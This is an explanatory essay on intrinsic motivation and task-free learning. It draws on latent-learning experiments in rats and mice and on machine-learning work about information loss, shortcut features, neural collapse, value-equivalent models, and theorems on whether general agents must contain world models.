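# Intrinsic Motivation and Learning Without a Given Task

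## What would it mean to learn without a task?

Psychologists use the term "intrinsic motivation" for doing something for its own sake, as people do crosswords. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed the term for systems that, without an assigned task, get reward for their own learning, for surprise or novelty, or for gaining control over their surroundings. In most AI training, by contrast, people choose a task, measure how well the system does it, and adjust the system until the measurement improves. This often works well for the chosen task. It is much less clear whether the system learns anything else along the way, or whether it could discover something its trainers did not already know. This doubt is one reason researchers have tried to build machines that learn without a task.

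### Some vocabulary

Training a system means adjusting it, usually in a great many small steps, so that some quantity, called the objective, goes up or down. A task is a particular job that people specify for the system, such as sorting returned clothes into a pile to resell and a pile to throw out. A machine can train on a task only once someone has turned it into an objective, such as the share of clothes that land in the right pile. But many objectives involve no task.

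Kinds of training differ mainly in where the feedback comes from. Supervised learning uses inputs paired with the right outputs, which somebody has to write. Self-supervised learning takes its targets from the data instead. For example, a system can guess the next word of a newspaper story and then check it against the text. Reinforcement learning is trial and error. An agent, meaning a system that acts, learns to collect more reward, much as a child learns to ride a bicycle by staying up and falling off, without being told which muscles to move. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012), a founder of the field, contrasts a critic, which only scores what the agent did, with a teacher, who states what it should have done.

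What the agent ends up with is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey" is a policy for one small decision. A good policy brings a high return, which is the sum of the reward still to come, usually with later reward counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly rewards lose weight the later they arrive.

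Trained networks also compute representations, which are internal descriptions of their inputs. A representation is like a doctor's short note on a patient, which is good or bad depending on what the next doctor needs to know. Transfer is the use of learning from one setting to do better, or learn faster, in another, as when a pianist takes up the organ and learns it faster than other beginners.

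### No task does not mean no objective

Learning without a task means learning without a job that people specify, but every proposed remedy for narrow learning still optimises something or selects for something. A system that predicts the next word learns by lowering its prediction error. A curious agent learns to collect reward, and only the formula for that reward is unusual. Novelty search ignores how well anything scores on a goal, but it still selects whatever differs from what it found before.

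This is Barto's starting point too. The learning process works the same way whatever produces the reward signal, so a researcher who wants a curious machine only has to change how the machine computes reward. Barto quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber, who put curiosity into a reinforcement learner in 1991: "There is no need for devising a separate system".

Extrinsic reward, then, is reward for doing a task that someone else has set, and intrinsic reward is reward that the agent computes from its own learning, surprise, novelty or control. Even extrinsic reward depends on processes inside the agent. A meal lies outside the animal, but the animal's nervous system turns it into a reward signal, so the two words don't simply mean "from outside" and "from inside". Baldassarre (2019) makes the same point in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* and offers a better test, based on what the mechanism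 measures and when its benefits come. Hunger tracks a bodily resource. It fades after a meal and comes back, and the meal is useful at once. Curiosity about a particular thing tracks what the animal knows. It fades for good once the animal has learned the thing (unless it forgets), and the knowledge may be useful only much later. The distinction is still blurry in places, and Barto concedes that it is hard to define formally.

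Intrinsic motivation differs from intrinsic value, which in ethics is the worth a thing has in itself, apart from what it leads to. University of Oxford's *Knowledge and surprise*, a lecture handout, defines curiosity as a desire for knowledge for its own sake, beyond its usefulness for getting things like food. But wanting a thing for its own sake does not make it good, as compulsive gambling shows, and a program can collect curiosity reward without wanting anything.

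### Rats that learned for nothing

The scientific case for learning without a task began with experiments on rats. In the early twentieth century, many behaviourist psychologists held that learning depends on reinforcement, such as food after a correct turn. Edward Tolman doubted this, and in 1930 he and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of rats through a difficult maze. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11 on (Ormrod, 2008, *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*). If learning depended on food, the third group should have started more or less from scratch on day 11 and improved as gradually as the always-fed rats had.

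Both unfed groups of rats had already improved somewhat without food. Once food appeared, the late-fed rats caught up almost immediately. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure drawn from the original data, each rat made one run a day, and the late-fed group did as well on day 12 as rats that had eaten there every day. Ormrod adds that the late-fed rats then surpassed the regularly fed ones. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze all along but had no use for the knowledge until there was food to reach. He called this latent learning. In his view, reinforcement changes what an animal does with its knowledge, and an animal can gain knowledge without reinforcement.

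Textbooks often treat this as settled. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected in particular to the claims that the experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement and that behaviourist theories cannot account for the results. One possible gap is that an unfed rat that reached the end box still got out of the maze, which may have worked as a weak reward. That would also help to explain why the unfed rats improved at all.

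Where a trial ends affects what rats gain from exploring. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) revisits an experiment by Karn and Munn. Some rats explored a maze for five days and always left it from the empty spot where food would later be. Others explored for just as long, but the experimenters lifted them out from anywhere in the maze. Both groups later learned the rewarded task better than rats that had not explored, and the rats that always left from the future food spot did best by a clear margin. So wandering alone helped, but part of the benefit in the Tolman design probably comes from the experimenters, who already knew the goal and ended every run there. A water-tank experiment by Sutherland and Linggard separates knowledge of the surroundings from knowledge of the goal. Rats that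 had learned the wrong place for a hidden platform were slower at first than rats new to the tank, then quickly overtook them.

Menezes and colleagues also show, in simulation, how an agent can learn a maze while its reward is zero. Their agent uses a successor representation, a running prediction of where it will go next. For each place s, action a and other place s′, the quantity M(s, a, s′) estimates how often the agent will visit s′ after taking that action, with later visits counting for less. The expected return of an action is then

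Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward at s′ and the sum runs over every place. In an empty maze R is zero everywhere, so Q is zero too, and no turn looks better than any other. M keeps improving all the same, because each step the agent takes corrects the last prediction. Put food somewhere and only R has to change. After 50 trials without reward, in which the agent made no visible progress towards the goal, it learned to reach the reward faster than an agent that had reward from the first trial. This is learning with no task and a perfectly definite objective, the accuracy of a prediction.

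The model shares the rats' weakness. M depends on the policy the agent followed while exploring, so poor exploration leaves a poor map. To imitate the rats' short confinement in the goal box, the modellers made the agent replay steps in which it stayed at the goal, which gave that spot extra weight before any reward arrived.

In a modern version of the experiment, *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice running through virtual corridors with textured walls. Some mice got water in one corridor and learned to tell it from the other, while others ran the same corridors without reward. Most of the changes in neural responses appeared in both groups. The main exception was a signal that predicted reward, which only the task mice developed. In a separate test, 11 mice spent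 ten days in the corridors without reward before training began, and they learned the task faster than 5 mice with no prior exposure. Another 7 mice spent the ten days in corridors with plain gratings on the walls. On the first day of active training, they could not tell the textured corridors apart, and neither could the mice with no prior exposure. All three groups were good at the task after five days. Unrewarded exposure therefore sped up learning, but only when the mice had seen the textures that the task would later use.

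Tolman later argued that rats carry a cognitive map, a layout of the space that lets them work out routes they have never run. His best-known evidence came from a maze in which many rats took what looked like a shortcut to the food after finding the old path blocked. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that this result replicates poorly. The maze also had a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have headed for the light. Latent learning does not depend on the shortcut result, but the stronger claims about cognitive maps partly do.

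### From curiosity to code

Latent learning shows that animals can learn without reward, but it doesn't explain why they explore. Theories built on hunger, thirst and similar needs could not easily explain why Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles in the 1950s without being given food. Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, recalled that psychologists had mostly ignored such behaviour until about fifteen years earlier. *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) summarises two distinctions he drew between kinds of curiosity. The first is between perceptual curiosity, an attraction to novel sights or sounds that fades with exposure, and epistemic curiosity, a desire for knowledge that he thought mainly human. The second is between specific curiosity, when an animal seeks a particular piece of information, and diversive curiosity, when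 it is bored and seeks stimulation of any kind.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later built a theory of human motivation on the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Barto quotes their definition of intrinsic motivation as doing something "because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable". People can be asked whether this is why they do something, but the label is harder to apply to animals. Kidd and Hayden give the example of a monkey that does a colour task to earn a look at its surroundings. It may be curious, or it may expect to see something useful. Natural selection may also have favoured seeking information because information is so often useful. Kidd and Hayden prefer to call curiosity a drive for information and leave its ultimate motive open. There is little doubt that animals seek information. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient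 exploration* (2021) reports that mice alone in a maze overnight spent 90% of their time there exploring, and kept exploring without any external reward.

Barto traces intrinsic motivation in AI to Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM, which steered its search by hand-written rules for what counts as interesting. Schmidhuber's curious learners and Richard Sutton's "exploration bonus" both appeared in 1991. In 2004 and 2005 Barto, Satinder Singh and their colleagues used intrinsic reward to help agents acquire reusable skills. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, who worked on robots that develop somewhat as infants do, then distinguished rewards for what an agent knows from rewards for what it can do. These ideas later entered mainstream machine learning through deep neural networks.

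### Three claims to test

The case for learning without a task rests on three claims that use the word "incentive". An incentive here is the pressure that training puts on a system to learn something because doing so improves performance on the objective, and the word does not imply that the system wants anything.

1. Training on a task gives a system no incentive to learn anything beyond the task.
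2. Such training therefore cannot find knowledge that people lack.
3. Objectives that name no task can repair this.

Two machines might sort returned clothes equally well, though only one also identifies the fabric. If fabric makes no difference to the sorting, both get the same score, and training doesn't favour either machine. If fabric predicts wear and so helps with the sorting, identifying it raises the score, and training will favour it. How much training rewards learning about the world therefore depends on how much the task requires, and a hard enough task may require a lot. A system can also learn things by accident that the task doesn't reward.

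The inference in the claim about discovery looks weak. It is plausible for supervised learning, where people wrote all the answers. But a critic can score a result that it could not produce. For example, anyone can see that a lock is open without knowing how to pick it. Rewarding an outcome might lead an agent to a method that nobody had thought of.

The claim about repair has two parts, that an objective without a task makes a system learn widely and that what it learns is useful. Baldassarre describes a way to test the second part by splitting an agent's life into two phases. In a 2019 robotics competition called REAL, a simulated arm with a camera and a gripper first played with objects, with no goal or reward. Then the organisers asked it to recreate particular arrangements of those objects and scored the result. Tolman's late-fed rats and the mice in the corridors went through much the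 same test. Ten days among the wrong patterns gave the mice no head start.

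## Why might training on one task leave everything else unlearned?

The claim that training on a task gives a system no incentive to learn anything else rests on how a single training step works. A neural network takes an input, such as a photograph, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. The output of a late layer is the network's representation of the photograph, and a final layer turns that into an answer. In supervised learning, training compares the answer with the right one and computes an error, called the loss. It then calculates each weight's gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

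The loss depends only on the network's answers, which is why the two clothes-sorting machines got the same score even though only one could identify the fabric. Training strengthens a feature (a property of the input that the network represents, such as colour) only if doing so would improve the answers. Information that the task doesn't use can't improve them, so training doesn't reward the network for learning it.

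In *Towards Lifelong Self-Supervision*, Wong (2016) objected that methods in which robots gather and label their own data for a single task "provide no notion of learning beyond the task at hand". Letting the robot do the labelling saves people work, but the robot still learns from one task.

However, most training also applies weight decay, a penalty on large weights that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the full objective depends on the weights as well as the answers.

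### Three fair coins

Suppose every input is a drawing with a shape (circle or square), a colour (red or blue) and a texture (smooth or rough), each chosen by an independent toss of a fair coin. There are eight equally likely kinds of drawing, so each drawing carries three bits of information. The task is to name the shape.

A network that keeps only the shape gets every answer right on the shape task. If it is then tested on colour, its best possible guess is right half the time, because its representation of a circle doesn't include the colour, and red and blue circles are equally common. Training a new final layer on top won't help, however long the training lasts. A network that had kept all three bits would have scored the same on shapes, and a new final layer could learn colour from it straight away.

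A tiny network shows what the gradients do. Write the shape as s and the colour as c, each either +1 or −1, and let the network's score in favour of "circle" be

score = a·s + v·u·c

where a is the weight on the shape, u is how strongly a hidden unit responds to colour, and v is how strongly the final layer uses that unit. Colour is independent of shape, so any non-zero v·u just adds a coin toss to the score, and the average loss is lowest when v·u is zero. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product v·u. The gradient for u is then v × g, the gradient for v is u × g, and g is zero once v·u is zero.

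If the final layer ignores colour, v is zero, both gradients vanish, and u stays at its initial value. If u started at zero, the hidden unit never responds to colour. Otherwise, the unit keeps responding to colour even though the final layer ignores it, and a later task could use that response. Weight decay changes this by removing a fixed fraction of u at every step. If that fraction is 0.0001, u halves roughly every 7,000 steps, until the hidden unit barely responds to colour.

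The lack of a reward for colour explains why a network might not learn colour, but not why it would lose colour information it already had. For that to happen, something has to remove the information.

### The smallest representation that does the job

We can define "keeps only the shape" precisely using mutual information. I(X; Z) is the number of bits of uncertainty about either X or Z that knowing the other removes. The values below are for the drawings X and four possible representations Z.

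| What Z keeps | I(X; Z) | I(Z; shape) | Best score on shape | Best score on colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Shape and colour | 2 bits | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| Shape, colour and texture | 3 bits | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| Colour | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 100% |

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives the standard definitions of sufficient and minimal representations. A representation Z is sufficient for a task Y when it keeps all the information in the input X that is relevant to the task, so that I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y). It is minimal when it has the smallest I(X; Z) of all sufficient representations. For the shape task, any representation that includes the shape is sufficient, but only the one-bit representation is minimal.

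They define a nuisance as anything that affects the input but carries no information about the task, and they prove that for any nuisance N and any sufficient Z,

I(Z; N) ≤ I(Z; X) − I(X; Y)

The right-hand side is the surplus, the number of bits the representation keeps beyond what the task needs. A representation that keeps both shape and colour has a surplus of 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the colour. A representation with zero surplus contains no information about any nuisance. Engineers usually want this, since a program that reads handwritten digits should ignore the colour of the ink. But colour is a nuisance only relative to the shape task, and the minimal representation lacks the information needed to sort the drawings by colour later.

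Do real networks end up near the minimum? Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that this is what supervised learning aims at. Their account treats a good representation as one that minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where the number β sets how much predictive information is worth relative to brevity. The image is of squeezing the input through a narrow neck that lets only the relevant part past. Their reason was statistical. A network trains on a limited sample, and the more complex its representation, the further its apparent success on that sample can stray from its success on new inputs. They concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", generalisation being good performance on inputs the network did not train on.

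Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported observing this. As they trained 50 small networks, the layers first gained information about the label, then went through a longer phase of losing information about the input. If this were true in general, training on one task would actively remove information about everything else, and that removal would be part of why the networks work.

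Compression doesn't seem to happen in every network. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that it depended on the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its total input. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) recounts that their networks with tanh, a curve that flattens at both ends, compressed in every layer. Their networks with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, did not compress but still generalised well. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) compared 20 studies, of which five found no compression and nine had mixed results.

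Much of the trouble is in measuring how much information a network preserves. An ordinary trained network always gives the same numbers for the same photograph. If each photograph in a collection gets a different list of numbers, one could in principle identify the photograph from its list, however similar the lists are, so no information has been lost. For continuous inputs, the true mutual information between the input and the network's numbers is infinite under most common activation functions. Researchers get a finite estimate by rounding the numbers into bins or adding noise, and that estimate drops when the lists bunch together. Geiger concludes that the published charts often show this bunching and not a loss of information, and that the demand for a minimal representation "appears unnecessary".

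Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by using networks whose hidden units are either on or off, which makes the information finite. They trained 375 networks on four data sets and looked only at very narrow layers, mostly of ten units or fewer, where the estimates are reliable. Compression was common, with a layer ending training with at least a quarter less information about the input than at its peak in a large majority of the experiments. One network trained on handwritten digits ended up with slightly more than 3.3 bits, about what it takes to tell ten digits apart, so its representation had mostly shrunk to one pattern per digit. Yet the correlation between information kept and accuracy ran from −0.76 to +0.86, depending on the network and the data. Weight decay often strengthened compression, but in some networks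 more decay meant that more information was kept, which the paper does not explain.

The framework is still in use, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies it to the training of large language models. But training an ordinary supervised network does not necessarily produce the minimal representation. Small layers sometimes come close to it, and a network can do its task well without reaching it.

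### What was there before training

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran an experiment much like the three-coin example. They made 100,000 images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, in every combination. They trained two standard image networks of the time, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one feature while the other two varied independently of it. Then they froze the network and trained a simple one-layer decoder to read each of the three features off the network's upper layers. The better the decoder does, the more available that feature is to a later task. They ran the same test on untrained networks with random weights.

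The untrained networks already preserved much of the information in their input, since random processing needn't destroy much of it. A decoder could identify colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image patch by patch). In a companion set of images, the "shape" was a large letter and the "texture" was the small copies of another letter that formed it. The decoder named either letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

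Hermann and Lampinen found that training a network on one feature made that feature easier to decode. The others became harder to decode than before training, though decoders still beat chance. Colour in a network trained on shape is therefore partly suppressed rather than unlearned, since it was decodable before training. They used a small weight decay throughout, so their results can't show how much of the suppression came from weight decay and how much from the task itself. They also found that networks trained on different features resembled each other less than each resembled an untrained network.

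The shape of a network accounts for a lot of the information it loses, and training seems to both add to that loss and reduce it. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) tested how well each layer's input could be reconstructed from its output in nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In seven of the nine, among the layers that combine more than one image position, the recoverable share of the input's variation fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. But the same layers also lose information when their weights are random, and how much a layer has to compress its input predicted the loss more consistently than depth did. The effect of training differed between network designs. Copying the directions that a trained layer picks out onto random weights tended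 to make the input easier to recover, while copying how strongly the trained layer stretches each direction made it harder.

### Shortcuts

The incentive argument covers information the task doesn't need. For much the same reason, networks also fail to learn things that would help with the task.

Suppose every circle in the training set of drawings happens to be red and every square blue, so that colour and shape each predict the label perfectly. A network that learns colour first soon gets nearly every answer right with high confidence, which leaves little error for shape to reduce. With the usual loss, training changes a useful weight in proportion to the probability the network still gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 50% for an undecided network and 1% for one that is 99% sure, so the pressure to learn shape becomes fifty times weaker than at the start. If the network is later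 shown a blue circle, it will probably call it a square.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues call such features shortcuts. A shortcut works on the training task but may fail when conditions change. Hermann and Lampinen recount the group's best-known example, that standard ImageNet networks classify objects by texture, whereas people go by shape. Geirhos's group and others reduced this reliance on texture by altering the training images. This fits the argument, since training stops reinforcing a feature that no longer predicts the label.

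Hermann and Lampinen tested which features a network learns when more than one predicts the label. When shape and colour both predicted it perfectly, the network learned colour. When shape and texture did, it learned shape, and texture became harder to read from one layer of AlexNet than it had been before training. The network preferred the features that a decoder could read more easily from it before training. They then trained a small network with an easy clue and a hard one that required combining several inputs. The network relied on the easy clue even when that clue was right only 80% of the time and the hard one was right 90% of the time. A later study with similar drawings, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found the biases listed in its title.

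This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the incentive argument, in which training finds whatever lowers the loss, because learning the harder clue would have lowered the loss further. Training moves in small steps from a particular starting point, and it tends to find solutions near that point. Wong mentions work by Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta in which a network trained on both pushing and grasping objects grasped better than one trained on grasping alone. Training on pushing evidently led the network to learn something useful for grasping that training on grasping alone had not.

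### When training goes on too long

Image networks usually keep training after they stop making mistakes on the training set. The loss is still above zero, because the network might give the right label a probability of 98% rather than 100%, so the weights keep changing. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image data sets and studied how the last layer changed during this phase.

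They found a pattern that they named neural collapse. All the training images of a class moved towards the class average until almost no variation within the class remained. The class averages spread out until they were equally far from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three classes. The final layer's weights lined up with those averages, and the layer in effect picked the class with the nearest average. In the three-coin case, full collapse would put every circle at one point and every square at another. The last layer would then hold no information about whether a drawing was red or rough, at least for the training drawings.

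The argument from outputs doesn't predict neural collapse, because a network could make identical decisions without it, as Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) point out in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. Something in training favours the collapsed arrangement. It may be the loss, which can reward tight clusters because they sharpen the boundaries between classes. Weight decay may also contribute, since Papyan and colleagues used it throughout training, as was standard.

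Whether collapse is good depends on what the network is for. Papyan and colleagues found that as collapse progressed, networks became more accurate on new images and harder to fool with deliberately misleading ones, and they counted these as benefits. Hui and colleagues found no collapse on images the networks had not trained on, so a new photograph of a dog still gets its own representation. They also found that in some settings, networks with more collapse transferred worse to another task. Networks whose training ends before one full pass through the data, including some trained on huge collections of web data, don't show collapse on their training data either.

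Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tested this more directly in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, adding a penalty in the main body to stop representations from bunching up, or collapsing. Each network also had a short final section with frozen weights that force collapse. They then trained fresh classifiers on each part's representation for eight other image collections, including flowers, birds and aircraft. The average error was 41.85% from the main body and 66.36% from the collapsed section in VGG17, 47.72% and 63.08% in ResNet18, and 52.63% and 63.53% in a small vision transformer.

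On the original 100 classes, the collapsed section did better, with 12.62% error against 15.52% in VGG17. It was also much better at detecting images from outside the classes it was trained on. Collapse therefore involves a tradeoff, and a developer who will only need those 100 classes should probably use the collapsed version.

The gap may not be due to collapse alone, because the two parts differ in other ways too. An ordinary VGG17, with no attempt to control collapse, had a transfer error of 49.54%, so the whole method lowered the error by about eight points. For the transformer it barely lowered the error at all. Replacing one standard way of rescaling the numbers between layers with another made a ten-point difference in VGG17, so the results depend heavily on engineering details that have nothing to do with the task. Still, across the layers of an ordinary VGG17, the more collapsed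 ones transferred worse (a correlation of −0.60), consistent with what Hui and colleagues had seen.

Collapse groups images by class, so it depends on labels. Self-supervised training has no classes to collapse to, but it still discards information. What it discards depends on how it makes its targets.

### A model that is right only where it pays

A reinforcement learning agent that plans with a world model can also fail to learn parts of how its surroundings work. It needs the model to predict what its actions will lead to, but it uses those predictions only to estimate return, so errors that leave the estimates unchanged do not affect its performance.

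Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a definition. Planning methods work by repeatedly updating a guess v about how good each situation is. For a policy π, the updated guess for situation s is

T_π v(s) = average of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

where r is the next reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the discount on later reward. The average is over the policy's actions and what they might lead to. Two world models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of guesses, if they produce the same updates for all of them. For that kind of planning there is nothing to choose between the two, even if one of them is wildly wrong about the world.

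An agent can plan perfectly for one task with a model that is wrong about much else. Suppose it faces one of the eight drawings and has two buttons, each of which changes the drawing to another with certain probabilities. A full model needs a probability for each of the eight next drawings in each of the 16 combinations of drawing and button. Each set of eight must add up to one, so seven are free, which gives the model 7 × 16 = 112 free numbers. Now suppose the reward depends only on shape, and the next shape depends only on the present shape and the button. To plan perfectly, the agent needs only the chance that the next drawing is a circle, which fixes one number in each of the 16 cases. The other 96 can be anything the rules of probability allow. For example, the model could predict that red drawings turn blue at every press when they never do.

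The agent has to learn about colour once colour affects reward, even indirectly. If red squares turn into circles more readily than blue ones, the agent has to keep track of colour to predict shape. Adding rewards also makes colour matter. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding a policy or guess can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and that with enough of them, only the true model is left. For the drawings, two policies (always press the left button, always press the right) and eight sufficiently different guesses determine all 112 numbers. Theorems on agents with many goals address how broad an agent's tasks must be before it has to learn its world.

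Grimm and colleagues present this as an advantage. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that the usual way of learning a model ignores how the model will be used, and may spend effort on things that don't matter. If the agent's model is too small to capture everything, training it to predict everything as well as it can may even miss a model that would have been exactly right for the job. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games by planning with a model trained to predict quantities such as reward and value.

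That is a good argument for learning narrowly if an agent has one fixed job. But if the job changes from shapes to colours, the agent's model may be wrong about colour in all 16 cases, and training on the old reward would not have corrected it.

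## When does a task force an agent to learn how its world works?

The agent with the eight drawings could ignore colour because its reward never depended on it. Few real-world jobs are so self-contained. A robot that has to keep a kitchen clean will meet greasy pans, glare off the sink, badly stacked plates and children who make new messes, and each of these sooner or later affects how clean the kitchen is. The strongest reply to the incentive argument starts from cases like this. Its proponents agree that training rewards only what the task requires, but they think a task in a rich enough world requires an enormous amount of knowledge about that world.

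### One reward in a rich world

The kitchen robot comes from *Reward is enough* by Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021). They hypothesise that intelligence and its various abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their other main example is a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger and gets no separate reward for memory or planning. To reduce its hunger well, it still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember where they are, and perhaps bluff so that rivals don't steal them.

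Silver and colleagues claim that abilities arise even when the reward isn't defined in terms of them, and that the choice of reward hardly matters. This is a much stronger claim than that an agent can learn an ability from a direct reward for it, such as a point each time it names an object correctly. Suppose an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect a lot of them, it may need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually run a company that collects pebbles.

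They also argue that such an agent must learn and can't just have the knowledge built in. A person born in the Arctic needs to know about ice and polar bears, while one born in Africa may need to know about savannah and lions. Far more knowledge could matter than any agent can hold, so an agent has to learn what its own circumstances require.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Its only reward came at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, and AlphaZero got good at all of them and found new opening sequences. But all this knowledge was about one game, and to play chess it had to train again. Its designers also gave it the rules, so it never had to find out how its world works. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that examples like this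 are far narrower than the world an animal lives in.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and said its defenders repeated it without specific evidence. The criticism has some merit. Tolman's unfed rats learned a maze that held no food, which looks like a problem for the hypothesis. A defender can answer that exploring helps rats survive in the long run. That may be true, but it's hard to think of an ability that one couldn't explain the same way after the fact. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argued that maximising reward does not explain knowledge, learning or language, and that the hypothesis overlaps heavily with radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had already noted one difference, that a reinforcement learning agent may build and use an internal state.

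*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the idea of representing reward as a single number. One number can represent a weighted mix of several aims, as Silver and colleagues had pointed out, but someone has to choose the weights.

The main problem with the incentive argument is that "rich" has no definition. An agent that succeeds in an environment must have the abilities that success there requires, but this is nearly true by definition. We want to know which environments and tasks require which knowledge, and how much of it.

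### Competence as something one can measure

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made an older attempt at an answer in 1970 with their good regulator theorem, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem establishes much less. It shows that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator follows a fixed rule, and people then interpret that rule as the model. The rule could be to do the same thing in every situation, so a heater that is always on might count as a model.

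Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can do in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. There is no reward. A world model here is a table of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on each estimate's error. For the eight drawings and two buttons, the table has 128 entries. This definition of "world model" is narrow, and Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators.

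A goal is a state to reach or an action to take, whether now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. They can also be alternatives, where achieving any one is enough. For example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, which takes several steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer. To choose well, it needs some idea of how likely each repair step is to work.

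For every goal of depth up to n, an agent with failure rate δ must have at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance of success. If the best possible robot succeeds 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 54% of the time. The agent must also always make the same choice in the same circumstances, but the definition places no other conditions on how it works or how it learned.

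### Reading probabilities off choices

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often the left button turns a smooth red circle into a smooth blue one, and can only find out by giving the agent goals. The researcher gives it an either-or goal in which it first presses a button to commit to a prediction, then tries the left button on the smooth red circle ten times, returning to that circle before each try. If its first press was the left button, it succeeds if the circle turns smooth blue at most k times, and if its first press was the right button, it succeeds if this happens more than k times.

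The agent can't change the odds once it has committed, so its only real decision is the first press. Suppose the true probability is 0.3.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

The researcher raises k one step at a time until the agent switches, which happens here at k = 3. The estimate is then (3 − ½) / 10 = 0.25, not far from 0.3. With more tries, the switch gives a more precise estimate of the probability.

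An imperfect agent may switch at a different point. With δ = 0.1, it may only choose an option at least 90% as likely as the better one. The options in every row of the table are further apart than that, so it has to switch at the same point as a perfect agent. With δ = 0.4, either choice is acceptable at k = 2, because 38% is slightly more than 60% of 62%. The agent might then switch one step early, which would lower the estimate to 0.15.

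Richens and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that the error in the estimate P̂ is never larger than

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the goal depth, and a goal with m tries at a transition has depth 2m + 1. For a transition with probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound at depth 2 is √(0.5 / 0.9), or about 0.75. This bound is uninformative, since any guess between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the truth. At depth 101, or 50 tries, the bound is √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.43 and 0.57.

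| Goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

The right-hand column is for an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. If it still did that well on goals made up of a thousand sub-goals, its choices would reveal a fairly accurate model of its world.

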